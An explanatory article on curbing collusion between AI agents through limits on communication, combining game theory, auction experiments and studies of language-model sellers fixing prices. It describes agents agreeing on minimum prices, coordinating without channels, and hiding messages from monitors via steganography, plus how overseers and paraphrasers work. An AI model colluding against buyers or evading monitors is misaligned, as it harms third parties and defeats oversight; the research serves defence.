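# Restricting communication between AI agents to prevent collusion

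## Collusion, channels and the people a restriction protects

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that repeatedly plans a step, takes it and observes the result. Firms let agents bid for contracts, set prices, negotiate and check one another's work. These agents can sometimes do better by colluding, which means coordinating at someone else's expense. One group of remedies restricts what they can communicate. These restrictions may forbid agents to talk, hide their bids or identities from one another, send their messages through a system that rewords them, or monitor what they say.

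Suppose a hospital asks two firms to quote for a year of cleaning, and each firm has an AI agent set its quote. The work would cost either firm $80,000, and the hospital will pay at most $120,000. The lower quote wins, and a coin toss settles a tie. If the agents can message each other first, they can easily find a profitable plan in which both quote $120,000. Each firm then has an even chance of a $40,000 profit, so its expected profit is $20,000 as long as both agents keep to the plan.

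If the hospital keeps the agents apart, each has to quote without hearing from the other. A quote of $110,000 then looks attractive, because against a rival at $120,000 it wins outright and earns $30,000. If both agents quote $110,000, each firm expects $15,000, but either could undercut the other with a quote of $100,000 and earn $20,000 for certain. The price therefore slides towards the $80,000 that the work costs, and the hospital saves whatever the sellers lose in joint profit.

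### What counts as collusion

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that collusion has no single agreed definition. They use the word to mean, in general, secretive cooperation between some parties at the expense of others. In *Secret Collusion among AI Agents*, Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues (2024) say that agents collude when they coordinate in ways that depart from the rules the system's designer intended. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), which the Australian government commissioned, defines algorithmic collusion as coordination that furthers the agents' own goals and breaks the rules of their shared environment.

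In practice, some conduct counts as collusion under one of these definitions but not another. Two pricing agents that watch each other's posted prices and drift upwards together have concealed nothing. They may also have broken no law, since, as Hammond and colleagues point out, existing legislation may not yet cover collusion by AI systems. But their customers still pay more. Defining collusion by the rules also makes it harder to ask whether a rule is fair, because if collusion is simply whatever the rule forbids, the rule is justified by definition.

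Collusion here means coordination between agents that benefits them at the expense of a principal or a third party. A principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. A third party is anyone affected by the agents' dealings who is neither one of the agents nor one of their principals. "At the expense of" means that the principal or third party fares worse than if the agents had acted independently. Collusion is often secret, illegal or intentional, but it doesn't have to be any of these. Reid and colleagues use "colluding" to describe a pattern of behaviour and its effects, without claiming that the systems have human-like intentions.

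Plenty of cooperation harms nobody, and most work on multi-agent systems tries to produce more of it. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) argues for building machines that cooperate better, but it makes an exception for cooperation that undermines useful competition. It notes that productive societies forbid students to share answers in an exam, journal reviewers to ask authors for payment, and firms to set prices jointly. The participants gain in each case, but they undermine a contest that other people rely on to reward effort, bring out private information and help put resources where they are most useful. If everyone shares answers in an exam, for example, future employers can't learn anything from the results.

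Collusion between AI agents takes three forms. In open collusion, which Reid and colleagues call explicit, the agents discuss the plan directly, as the cleaning firms' agents did while the hospital let them talk. Anyone who can read their messages has a fair chance of noticing.

Tacit collusion involves no messages. Suppose the hospital tenders every month and publishes the winning quotes. If one agent cuts its price in March and its rival matches the cut in April, both firms earn less from then on. After enough rounds, each agent may settle on a high quote because low ones have earned less. Reid and colleagues cite the German petrol market, where margins rose after stations adopted pricing algorithms that had no explicit channel between them. Those algorithms were older and simpler than today's language models.

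In the remaining form, steganographic collusion, agents hide messages inside ordinary-looking ones or in ordinary-looking actions. They can use a choice of words, a shift of emphasis, or the size or timing of a bid. Motwani and colleagues call this "secret collusion" and found in tests that language models' capacity for it grows as the models become more capable.

The distinction matters because a ban on messages ends open collusion between agents that have no other link, but agents can still learn to collude tacitly from published quotes. A transcript that shows no collusion is therefore good evidence that agents aren't colluding openly, but weak evidence against other forms of collusion.

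The boundaries are also less firm for AI agents than the three names suggest. Hammond and colleagues expect the line between explicit and tacit collusion to blur, because agents' communication can take forms very different from human speech. For example, a bid is an offer to the buyer, but it can also be a signal to the other bidder. It therefore helps to define "channel" broadly, as anything that one agent can vary and another can observe, such as messages, bids, timing and shared files. A covert channel carries information that its designer did not intend it to carry.

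Agents can behave alike even with no channel between them. Hammond and colleagues note that two decisions may match because they have a common cause, and two copies of one model reading the same tender documents already have much in common. If both bid $120,000 because of their shared training, it is debatable whether they have coordinated. The hospital pays the same price either way, and separating the agents would not have helped it.

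### Who gains, who pays and who sets the rule

The hospital's tender involves agents (the two programs that submit quotes), principals (the two cleaning firms) and a third party (the hospital). The restrictor is whoever imposes the rule on communication. Here that is also the hospital, because it runs the tender, but in other cases it may be a principal, an auctioneer, a platform or a state.

Neither cleaning firm has a commercial reason to object if its agent colludes, because quoting $120,000 by arrangement and winning half the time earns it a healthy profit. Reid and colleagues consider this unusual. In most of the failures they study, the organisation that deploys the agent suffers, but here it typically benefits, while the collusion harms consumers and the integrity of the market. They conclude that the shared rules of the marketplace have to require safeguards, such as replacing free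 text between agents with structured forms or logging agents' messages and reasoning. A firm could adopt these measures itself, but it profits from successful collusion.

Their worked example is an online marketplace where several large retailers each run a pricing agent instructed to maximise margin. Prices settle well above the competitive level, although no agent was told to collude, and shoppers pay the difference. The marketplace's terms forbid collusion, and its operator can compare prices across all the sellers and suspend an agent, which no single shopper can do. The restrictor here is an intermediary acting for shoppers, who have no say in how the agents work and may never learn that anything was wrong.

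By contrast, a software company that uses one agent to write code and another to review it bears the loss itself if the reviewer passes faulty work and both agents still score well on the company's measures. As the principal of both agents, the company has every reason to restrict them and usually the power to do so. Hammond and colleagues warn that many proposals for making AI safe set one system to attack or check another, and so depend on the systems not cooperating in this way. They add that the agents' interests may align from the start, in a way nobody wanted, so the agents need not overcome any rivalry to cooperate.

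Whether coordination between agents is harmful depends on whose interests are considered. In the software company, agents that agree to pass bad code betray their only principal. The restriction protects that principal, which owns the agents and imposes the restriction itself. In the tender, agents that agree to quote $120,000 serve their two principals faithfully but overcharge the hospital. Restricting them deliberately makes their principals poorer for someone else's benefit, which requires a justification that the software company does not have to give.

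### The prosecutor and the warden

Two well-known stories about prisoners help to show what a restriction on communication can do. They have similar names and different lessons.

The prisoner's dilemma originally had no story about prisoners. In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute with military clients, had two colleagues play the game a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker, a Princeton mathematician, added the story to make the idea accessible to an audience of psychologists at Stanford, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997). Later citations of the source varied so much that Rasmusen (2005), an economist then writing a textbook, got an explanation from Tucker himself. The name seems to have first appeared in print in 1957, in a book by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa.

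*Does the Prisoner's Dilemma Refute the Coase Theorem?* (Guerra-Pujol and Martínez-García, 2014) reproduces Tucker's one-page handout of May 1950. The police have charged two men with a joint offence and hold them separately. They tell each man that if only one confesses, he will receive a reward of one unit and the other will pay a fine of two. If both confess, each will pay a fine of one. Each also has reason to believe that if neither confesses, both will go free. Each cell of the table lists prisoner I's payoff first and prisoner II's second.

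| | II stays silent | II confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **I stays silent** | 0, 0 | −2, +1 |
| **I confesses** | +1, −2 | −1, −1 |

If prisoner II stays silent, prisoner I gains 1 by confessing and gets 0 by staying silent. If prisoner II confesses, prisoner I loses 1 by confessing and 2 by staying silent. Confessing is better in both cases, so in game theory terms it dominates silence. The same holds for prisoner II. Both therefore confess and lose 1 each, although both would have preferred the 0 they would have got if both had stayed silent.

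A game has this structure if its payoffs satisfy *T* > *R* > *P* > *S*. A player gets *T* (temptation) for defecting alone, *R* (reward) if both cooperate, *P* (punishment) if both defect, and *S* (sucker) for cooperating alone. Tucker's payoffs, in that order, are 1, 0, −1 and −2. The cleaning firms face the same structure if each agent must choose between $120,000 and $110,000, with expected profits of $30,000, $20,000, $15,000 and $0.

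Joint confession, which textbooks usually treat as the bad outcome of the prisoner's dilemma, is bad for the prisoners but good for the authorities. In Luce and Raiffa's version, which Guerra-Pujol and Martínez-García also quote, the district attorney is certain that the suspects are guilty of a specific crime but lacks the evidence to convict them at trial. He needs a confession, so he keeps them apart to prevent them from agreeing to stay silent, which game theorists call "cooperation". The prisoners act for themselves, so the story has no principals, but it does have a restrictor, the district attorney, who works on behalf of the public.

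He also does two separate things. He cuts the channel between the suspects by putting them in separate cells, and he changes what each stands to gain by making his offer. Without the offer, a suspect would lose nothing by staying silent, and separation would achieve little. The hospital likewise depends on its rule that the lower quote wins. If confessing is a suspect's dominant choice, meaning he does better by it whatever his partner does, it remains so after the two have talked for an hour. Talking helps the prisoners only if it lets them make a bargain that something will enforce, such as the prospect of meeting again.

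The second story comes from the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons, then at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. In 1983 he described two accomplices in widely separated cells who are allowed to write to each other, but only through the warden's couriers. The warden suspects an escape plan and lets a message through only if he can read everything in it and finds it innocuous. The prisoners accept these terms because they cannot plan anything without some contact. Simmons called their task the prisoners' problem. They must establish a "subliminal channel", a way of communicating secretly through messages the warden reads.

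Simmons's warden permits the exchange because he hopes to pass off a forged or altered letter as genuine. The prisoners foresee this and insist on a way to authenticate what they receive. Later writers on steganography distinguished passive wardens from active ones. A passive warden only reads the messages and punishes the prisoners if he detects a hidden one, so a hidden message only has to look ordinary. An active warden alters the messages, so a hidden message must also survive the alteration.

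American postal censors in the Second World War were active wardens in this sense. They deleted the X's that lovers put in letters, moved the hands of watches sent by post and rephrased telegrams. One censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased", and the recipient replied, "is father dead or deceased?" The new wording meant the same thing, but the exact word had evidently mattered to the recipient.

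Motwani and colleagues apply the distinction between passive and active monitors to AI agents and add a second one, between the channel and the agent itself. In their scheme, a passive monitor may read only the messages, or it may also inspect each agent's internal state and simulate its behavior. An active monitor may insert messages into the channel, or it may also modify the agents' states, which a human warden could not do to a prisoner.

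People who restrict communication between AI agents can prevent contact, as the prosecutor does, or supervise it, as the warden does. They have reason to choose supervision, because agents often have to exchange information to do their work at all. An agent that reviews code, for example, has to receive the code from the agent that writes it.

### What a restrictor can change

One general way of thinking about remedies, which Hammond and colleagues take from earlier work on games, treats each of them as a change to the agents' actions, their observations or their rewards. Fines and bonuses work on rewards. Restrictions on communication work mainly on what agents can do and observe, and a restrictor such as the hospital has five places to apply them:

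- What the agents see. The hospital can take sealed bids, so that neither agent learns the other's quote before submitting its own, and it can decide how much to publish afterwards.
- Whom they can identify. If an agent cannot tell which firm it is bidding against, it has trouble honouring a bargain with that firm, or punishing a breach.
- Which channels exist. The hospital can bar messages between bidders, or replace free text with a form that has room for a price and a date.
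- How messages are worded. A paraphraser rewrites each message before delivery, keeping its meaning and changing its wording, much as the censor did with the telegram.
- What somebody inspects. A monitor, human or automatic, can read messages, look through the agents' records of their reasoning, or compare quotes across many tenders for patterns that independent bidders would be unlikely to produce.

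Most of these measures also disadvantage honest users. For example, withholding the winning quotes would deny the bidders' agents a record from which they can learn to stop undercutting each other, but taxpayers could no longer use those quotes to check what the hospital spends.

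## What communication does for colluding agents

Colluding agents have to choose a plan, divide the gain, check that everyone keeps to the plan, and punish anyone who doesn't. Each task needs different information, so communication helps with some much more than others.

Suppose the hospital holds its cleaning tender every month, with the same cost of $80,000 and the same ceiling of $120,000. To choose a plan, the two agents need to know roughly what the hospital will pay and which price the other has in mind, and they can settle both in one exchange of messages.

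Firms that are alike can easily divide the gain by coin toss. But if one firm could do the work for $70,000, the pair would earn most by letting that firm win every month and give the other part of its profit. Such a transfer between colluding agents is called a side payment. To agree on its size, the agents need to know each other's costs, but the lower-cost firm has a reason to overstate its own, because the other could demand a larger share if it knew the true figure.

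Colluding agents need evidence of what the others did to check that they kept to the agreement. A message that reads "I quoted $120,000" is poor evidence, because an agent that broke the agreement would send it too. If the hospital publishes the quotes, the agents can check on each other without communicating.

To punish a cheater, an agent has to know who cheated and have some way to hurt the cheater, usually by cutting its own price in later rounds. Punishment deters only agents that expect it, so the agents need a shared understanding of what will follow a breach, which they can state in advance or learn from experience.

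### Why a promise is not enough

If the hospital holds only one tender, talk alone doesn't change either agent's best move, just as it wouldn't in the prisoner's dilemma. If both agents promise to quote $120,000 and one keeps its promise, the other earns nearly $40,000 by quoting a dollar less, compared with an expected $20,000 if it also quotes $120,000. Game theorists call such promises cheap talk because they cost nothing to send and aren't binding.

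Now suppose each agent deposits $25,000 with a go-between, who keeps the money if that agent undercuts. An agent that cheats earns just under $15,000 after losing its deposit, so each agent does better by keeping its promise, provided it expects the other to do the same. This only works if the agents cannot take their deposits back and the go-between can see the quotes. If the plan is for one firm to win and pay the other for staying out, the agents also need a way to move money. Someone restricting the agents can therefore break a one-off bargain by removing commitment, verification or side payments, whichever the bargain relies on, even if the agents can still talk.

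Human cartels face the same problem, since no court will enforce their agreements. Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. tacit collusion*, point out that firms therefore have the same incentives to keep such an agreement whether or not they have talked. When firms compete repeatedly, the possible equilibria (sets of strategies in which no firm gains by changing its own strategy alone) are often the same too. They find this hard to reconcile with competition policy, which treats talk between firms as fundamentally different from silent coordination.

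### How long a cheat can go unnoticed

When the agents meet in the same market repeatedly, they may not need a go-between, because an agent that cheats today can lose profit later. Let *C* be an agent's profit per round while both collude, *D* its profit in a round when it cheats and the other doesn't, and *N* its profit per round when they compete, with *D* > *C* > *N*. The discount factor *d*, between 0 and 1, is what a dollar of next round's profit is worth now. It reflects impatience and the chance that there will be no next round.

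Suppose the other agent discovers the cheating after *k* rounds and competes from then on. An agent that colludes forever earns

*C* + *dC* + *d*²*C* + … = *C* / (1 − *d*).

An agent that cheats earns *D* for *k* rounds and *N* in every round after that, which comes to

[*D*(1 − *d*ᵏ) + *Nd*ᵏ] / (1 − *d*).

Colluding is at least as good if *C* ≥ *D*(1 − *d*ᵏ) + *Nd*ᵏ. Rearranged, the condition is

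*d*ᵏ ≥ (*D* − *C*) / (*D* − *N*).

If *C* = 5, *D* = 10, *N* = 0 and *d* = 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.5. The values of *C*, *D* and *N* are very nearly the cleaning firms' monthly profits, in units of $4,000, if competition drives the price down to cost. Since 0.9⁶ is about 0.53 and 0.9⁷ is about 0.48, collusion can be sustained with a delay of six rounds but not seven. Colluding forever yields a total profit of 50, while cheating yields 46.9 if it goes unnoticed for six rounds and 52.2 if it goes unnoticed for seven.

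Less patient agents tolerate only shorter delays, so with *d* = 0.8 the limit falls from six rounds to three. More agents also make collusion harder, because each one's share shrinks while the profit from undercutting everyone stays the same. Five firms splitting the same business would get 2 each, which raises the right-hand side to 0.8 and, at the original *d*, lowers the limit to two rounds. This pattern fits the pricing experiments in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), where language-model sellers charged more when their instructions gave a higher discount factor. Three patient sellers priced 36% above the competitive level, while five priced only 3% above it.

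The condition has no term for messages, but messages can help the agents meet it. For example, the agents can use them to pick a plan with a high *C*, or to convince each other that they will compete after a breach. Messages can also shorten *k* if one agent passes on evidence that another has cheated.

The condition also assumes that the agents can recognise cheating from its effects. If the hospital tells the losing firm only that it lost, an unlucky coin toss looks the same as an undercut. A firm might wait for six losses in a row before it retaliates, but a fair coin produces six straight losses one time in 64, so the firm would sometimes start a price war with a partner that had not cheated. Those wars make collusion worth less than 50, and the margin at six rounds was already thin. *Frequency of Interaction, Communication and Collusion*, by Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo, describes the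 same tension. Frequent interaction makes collusion easier because each defection gains less before the others can respond, but if the signals are noisy, firms that can respond quickly may punish on too little evidence.

Collusion faces a different problem when the agents know which round is last. Nobody can punish cheating in that round, so a purely calculating agent cheats then. That leaves it nothing to lose by cheating in the round before, and so on back to the first. People and language models don't always reason this way, which is one reason to look at experiments.

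### Talk between human sellers

In laboratory markets, people collude more when they can talk, even though what they say isn't binding. Fonseca and Normann ran Bertrand markets, in which firms compete by setting prices, and compared groups that could communicate with groups that couldn't. Talking raised profits for any number of firms, most of all in medium-sized industries.

*Why factors facilitating collusion may not predict cartel occurrence* reports a similar comparison in Cournot markets, where firms choose quantities. Pairs of firms colluded more easily than larger groups when they could not communicate, but groups of two, four and six colluded about equally well when they could exchange written messages. The benefit of communication therefore grew with the number of firms. These results suggest that banning messages would reduce collusion least between two rivals, like the cleaning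 firms.

The messages people can send also affect collusion. In *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion*, Cooper and Kühn (2014) used a game in which cooperation can last if players share an understanding that cheating will be punished. Credible threats of punishment made before play helped collusion most, and promises to collude also helped. When the experimenters restricted which messages players could send, players made no credible threats, although they could still threaten punishment. An earlier version with the same title (2009) reported that even minimal communication produced a burst of collusion, but that it collapsed quickly when players could not say how they would respond to each other's moves.

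Cooper and Kühn found that players colluded more when they could talk again after a breach, although some theories predict that they would collude less. According to those theories, if a price war hurts both sides, they can agree to call it off, and players who expect this won't be deterred by the threat of one. Renegotiation apparently helped collusion because players often scolded cheats in strong terms, which punished the cheats while barely hurting anyone else. It isn't obvious that scolding would work on a language model.

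Announcing prices helps sellers collude less than conversation does. In the experiments in *The Relative Efficacy of Price Announcements and Express Communication for Collusion*, non-binding announcements helped sellers settle on a high price only when there were two sellers and they were alike. In Freitag, Roux and Thoni's *Communication And Market Sharing* (2020), exchanging hard information, which the recipient can verify, raised prices slightly, while exchanging soft information, which the recipient can't verify, raised them substantially. This suggests that the firms in that experiment needed help agreeing on a plan more than they needed help monitoring each other.

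Once people have an understanding, they may not need to keep talking. In Fonseca and Normann's experiments, industries continued to collude successfully after the experimenters disabled communication, according to a talk abstract in Copenhagen Business School's *SEMINAR 12 March 2012* (2012). Someone who closes a channel between agents only after noticing high prices may therefore be too late.

### Language models in a double auction

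*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test of open talk between language-model sellers. Five buyer agents and five seller agents traded an unspecified metal for 30 rounds in a continuous double auction, where buyers post bids, sellers post asks, and a trade takes place whenever a bid reaches an ask. Each agent could trade one lot per round. Each lot was worth $100 to a buyer and cost a seller $80, and the price of a trade was the average of the bid and the ask. Agrawal and colleagues took $90, the midpoint of the two valuations, as the competitive price.

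In the main comparison, every agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. In ten sessions, each seller could send one message per round to all the other sellers, who received it in the next round. In another ten, the sellers had no message channel. Each seller had instructions to maximise its company's profit, with no suggestion that it use the channel to collude. Another model then read the sellers' recorded reasoning, but not their messages, and scored it from 1 to 4 for signs of coordination.

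Sellers with a channel scored significantly higher for coordination. They asked for more than $90 on average, and their asks grew more alike as the session went on. Sellers without a channel also showed some cooperative reasoning, but after the first ten rounds they no longer asked for more than the competitive price. Yet the sellers who talked earned less in total. Agrawal and colleagues report these averages, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

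| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| Talk allowed | $90.52 [88.06, 92.87] | $450.60 [380.92, 521.33] |
| No talk | $87.71 [86.18, 89.69] | $612.82 [385.01, 919.44] |
| Talk, pressure from the CEO | $96.26 [95.84, 96.60] | $377.81 [200.40, 592.63] |

The likely explanation is that sellers who held out for high prices sold fewer lots. Dividing total profit by the average margin gives roughly 43 lots for the talking sellers and 79 for the silent ones, out of a possible 150. The pressured sellers, whose instructions warned that they would be decommissioned if they failed to keep healthy margins, traded at by far the highest prices and had the lowest average profit of the three groups. However, with ten sessions per condition, the profit intervals overlap heavily, so the results show only that talking did not clearly raise profits, not that it lowered them.

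Collusion, as defined here, requires the agents to benefit, so many of these sessions were failed attempts. The buyers still lost, since they paid more and probably bought less. Each untraded lot also wasted the $20 by which a buyer's valuation exceeded a seller's cost.

The sellers' model made some difference. When all the sellers could talk and the buyers ran on a mixture of models, the average trade price was $91.44 with GPT-4.1 sellers and $88.63 with sellers running on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The Claude sellers were more willing to lower their asks to get a deal. A group of three GPT-4.1 and two Claude sellers had an average price between those two and the highest average profit, though the intervals again overlap.

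Agrawal and colleagues also tried an overseer, a model that read the sellers' messages and could trigger a permanent limit of five characters per message. The average trade price fell to $86.24. But the sellers knew about the overseer from the start, so the fall could have come from that knowledge, the limit or both. With both the overseer and the CEO's pressure, the price was $96.16, almost exactly the same as under pressure alone.

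### Do newer models behave the same way?

In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) reused the double auction with a newer model, GPT-6-Luna, in a small pilot of five 20-round sessions. Every session had both seller chat and the CEO's pressure. All five sellers asked the same price in every round, yet by the end only one session was trading above $92, at $97.13, while the others were trading between $86.68 and $90.50. The pilot had no sessions without chat, so it can't show whether chat made a difference.

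It did expose a weakness in the market itself. There are as many buyers as sellers, and each can trade only one lot per round, so a seller gains no extra business by undercutting the others. As Cahyono observes, this means nothing pulls the price back to the competitive level. All ten agents could trade at any price between $80 and $100, so $90 is more a convention than a prediction. A seller may still want to lower its ask if buyers are holding out, as they seem to have done in the 2025 sessions, but that is bargaining with the buyers, and the sellers face no prisoner's dilemma among themselves. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) makes a similar point about its own planned experiment with seller messages, where the theory predicts no collusion unless demand is scarce enough to give sellers a reason to compete.

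Sellers in pricing games have a reason to undercut each other, since customers go to the cheaper seller. In one simulation in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents used their channel from the first turn to propose and agree on a fixed price of 15. In another case, agents that commented on their own prices without making an agreement also converged on 15, but only around the tenth turn.

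Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes a Bertrand game in which three to eight agents with identical wholesale prices each tried to maximise their own profit. Given a private channel, they began colluding almost at once and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One agent argued in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin". When the experimenters removed every direct channel, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Anthropic does not report price levels, profits or the number of runs, so the account shows that such agents readily agree on prices but not how much they gained from the private channel.

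Anthropic also had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they could communicate. They all settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same time, which badly reduced their rewards. Anthropic attributes this to copies of a model behaving similarly. This similarity may help agents agree on a plan, since each is likely to propose what the others would have proposed, but it may also lead them all to abandon the plan together.

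A shared high price doesn't show whether the agents would punish a cheat. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) test this by copying a running market, forcing one agent in the copy to cheat for a single round, and comparing its rival's next moves with those of the same rival in the original market. They count the collusion as enforced if the rival responds more aggressively than an agent that maximises only its current profit, and if cheating is unprofitable. In a pricing game without messages, GPT-5.2 matched a forced 10% price cut in full, though only two of its eight sessions reached cartel-like prices.

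Tran and Yu also gave pairs of traders a message channel, in a different market. Each trader privately knew what an asset was worth and could earn more if both placed smaller orders, because large orders moved the price against them. The traders ran on small open models and could send up to 30 words per round. For one model, Qwen3-8B, Tran and Yu excluded messages that put the asset's value at zero, because trading little is the best policy in that case anyway. About four in five of the remaining messages they analysed proposed acting together, but over half proposed trading more, and far fewer proposed smaller orders. The pairs traded much more aggressively than would be expected even under ordinary competition. None of the Qwen3-8B messages threatened to punish cheating, and when Tran and Yu forced one trader to deviate, its partner did not respond.

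## Sealed bids

A bidding ring is a group of bidders who agree not to compete in an auction. The ring typically chooses one member to win at a low price, and the others stay out or bid too low to compete. Like other colluding agents, ring members have to worry about cheating, since any member could bid for an object it had agreed to lose. How much a cheat can gain depends on the auction's rules, especially on whether bidders can see each other's bids before the auction closes.

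In an ascending auction, bidding is open and the price rises until one bidder remains. In a sealed-bid auction, each bidder submits one bid without seeing the others, and the highest wins. The winner pays its own bid in a first-price auction and the highest losing bid in a second-price auction. The hospital's tender is a first-price sealed-bid auction in reverse, since the lowest quote wins and the hospital pays the winner that amount.

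### One ring under three sets of rules

Suppose two agents, A and B, are bidding for an object that is worth 10 to A's principal and 8 to B's, and both agents know this. The seller won't accept less than its reserve price of 2. If the agents compete in an ascending auction, B drops out at 8, so A wins, pays about 8 and earns about 2. If B agrees to stay out, A pays 2 and earns 8. By colluding, the two agents together gain about 6, all of it from the seller.

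Suppose B cheats in the ascending auction by bidding 3. A sees the bid and can keep outbidding B until the price reaches 10. B would have to pay more than 10 to win something worth 8, so cheating earns it nothing. Long delays in detecting cheating can ruin collusion, but here A notices at once and responds before B has made any money. The ring can therefore hold even if the two never meet again.

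In a second-price sealed auction, A can punish B for breaking their agreement without seeing B's bid. A bids 10 in advance. If B stays out, A pays the reserve price of 2. If B bids 9, A still wins but pays 9. If B bids 11, B wins and pays 10 for an object worth 8. A's high bid costs it nothing as long as B keeps its word. *Cartel Stability in Sealed Bid Second Price Auctions* (von Ungern-Sternberg, 1988) showed that this format makes collusion much easier, even if the ring's chosen winner isn't the member who values the object most. The ring could choose B, for instance, and have it bid 10, which would leave A no profit from outbidding it.

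Bidders can enforce collusion in a similar way when a seller offers many identical units at a single price. *What Really Matters in Auction Design* (Klemperer, 2002) explains that each bidder offers a very high price for slightly less than its agreed share, so anyone who tries to take more than its share makes everyone pay that price. Britain's electricity regulator believed that implicit collusion had occurred in a market of this kind, and in March 2001 it introduced sealed bids in which winners pay what they bid.

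In a first-price sealed auction, A pays whatever it bids, so it has to bid close to 2 to make the ring worthwhile. B can then bid 2.01, take the object and earn 5.99, and A finds out only when the seller opens the bids. If A expects this, it will bid more, but only a bid of about 8 is safe, because B can't profit from beating it. A then earns 2, the same as it would without a ring.

A could offer B a side payment to stay out, but B would want nearly 6, which is A's whole gain from the ring. A third bidder who valued the object at 7 would also want nearly 5, and A would then pay more than it saved through the ring. The losers would also have to trust A to pay them after it had won.

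Robinson (1985), in *Collusion and the Choice of Auction*, showed that, in general, rings are stable in open ascending auctions but not in sealed auctions where the winner pays its own bid. Robinson suggests that this may help explain why sellers use such sealed auctions so often. However, an ascending auction does not guarantee a stable ring. B earns nothing by cheating, but it also earns nothing by staying out unless A pays it. Hinloopen, Onderstal and Treuren (2019), in *Cartel stability in experimental first-price sealed-bid and English auctions*, show that the ascending, or English, auction has many other equilibria in which the ring's losers bid after all.

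### Choosing the winner without side payments

The example assumed that A and B know each other's values, but most rings have to ask their members. *Bidding Rings* (1992), by the economists Preston McAfee and John McMillan, analysed this problem for rings that can make their members obey. If members can't pay one another, each has a reason to exaggerate, because claiming a high value costs nothing and makes the ring more likely to choose that member to win. McAfee and McMillan showed that, under fairly general conditions, the best such a ring can do is have every member who values the object above the reserve price bid exactly that price. The seller then has to pick a winner at random.

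If A and B did this, each would win half the time. A would expect to earn 4 and B 3, a total of 7, compared with 8 if A always won. Side payments recover the missing 1. The ring can hold a private auction beforehand, called a knockout, in which members bid for the right to win the main auction and whoever gets it compensates the rest.

The seller receives 2 with or without side payments. McAfee and McMillan assume that the ring can enforce its decisions, so blocking transfers between the agents makes this ring slightly poorer but doesn't raise the price. Sealing the bids in a first-price auction helps the seller by making those decisions harder to enforce.

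### What happened in the laboratory

Hinloopen and colleagues tested Robinson's argument on 144 students in Amsterdam, half in each format. In each of at least 35 rounds, they put the students into new groups of three and showed everyone all three values. They told the member with the highest value to bid and the other two to stay out. Nothing enforced the agreement. There was no reserve price, so a lone bidder in the ascending auction got the object for nothing.

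| | First-price sealed | Ascending |
|---|---|---|
| Rings in which someone cheated | 92% | 68% |
| Members who bid after being told to stay out | 69% | 45% |
| Seller's revenue, as a share of the second-highest value | 98% | 58% |
| Auctions won by the bidder with the highest value | 78% | 93% |

The ascending auction's low revenue came mainly from the rings that held, which paid nothing. When a ring broke, the seller received 85% of the second-highest value. Sealed bids protected the seller largely because chosen winners feared cheating. They couldn't tell whether the others would stay out, so they bid almost as much as the second-highest value, as A had to in the example. Revenue in the sealed auction was therefore about the same whether or not anyone cheated.

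Some students stayed out of the sealed auction even though they could have expected to profit by bidding. Hinloopen and colleagues suggest that these students saw the agreement as a promise and preferred to keep it. In a second study, 54 students stayed in the same groups of three throughout, and rings were again more stable in the ascending auction.

Other experiments found no such advantage for first-price auctions. Llorente-Saguer and Zultan (2014), in *Auction Mechanisms and Bidder Collusion*, ran two-person auctions with 192 participants in Bonn. In half of the sessions, one bidder could first offer the other a bribe to stay out, and a bidder who accepted could no longer bid. Bidders offered and accepted similar bribes in first-price and second-price auctions, although theory predicted bribes only in the second-price ones.

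Failed negotiations also distorted bidding in first-price auctions. Rejecting a bribe suggested that a bidder valued the object highly, and both sides adjusted their bids accordingly. When bribes were possible, the object went to the person who valued it less in 16.7% of first-price auctions, compared with 7.9% of second-price auctions. The first-price format also lost its usual revenue advantage.

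In *Fighting collusion in auctions*, Hu and colleagues (2011) let bidders pay to form a ring and then hold a knockout. The experimenters enforced the side payments and the losers' promise to stay out of the main auction. Rings formed at least as often before first-price auctions as before ascending ones. According to Llorente-Saguer and Zultan, Hu and colleagues attributed this to competing bidders' tendency to bid too much in first-price auctions, which gives them more to gain from avoiding competition.

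These results don't contradict Robinson's. Ring members are tempted to break their promises when bids are sealed, but the bidders in these two experiments couldn't break theirs. An AI agent can bind itself to a promise in much the same way if it can leave a deposit with a go-between, as in the earlier example of the cleaning firms.

In an experiment by Agranov and Yariv, which Hinloopen and colleagues review, talk alone lowered bids only a little. When bidders could also send each other money after the auction, very low prices became common in both first-price and second-price auctions, although nothing obliged anyone to pay. But in an earlier experiment by Hinloopen and Onderstal, every bidding ring collapsed under first-price rules, even though each of the two losers was due a quarter of the object's value. A loser could have earned much more than that by outbidding a low bid. These experiments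 suggest that a seller should not rely on sealed bids alone if the bidders can easily pay one another or bind themselves to a deal.

### Real auctions

From 2008 to 2011, motor traders in Singapore rigged government auctions of seized and decommissioned vehicles. The traders attended these open, ascending auctions in person. Singapore's competition submission to the OECD, *Auction Design Involving Government-Run Auctions and Serial Collusion* (2015), explains that everyone could see who was bidding. The ringleader approached some bidders after an auction and asked them to hold back in future, and the ring quickly recruited newcomers because there were so few traders that a new face stood out. The case fits the expectation that open auctions help rings, but it includes no comparison with sealed sales of similar vehicles.

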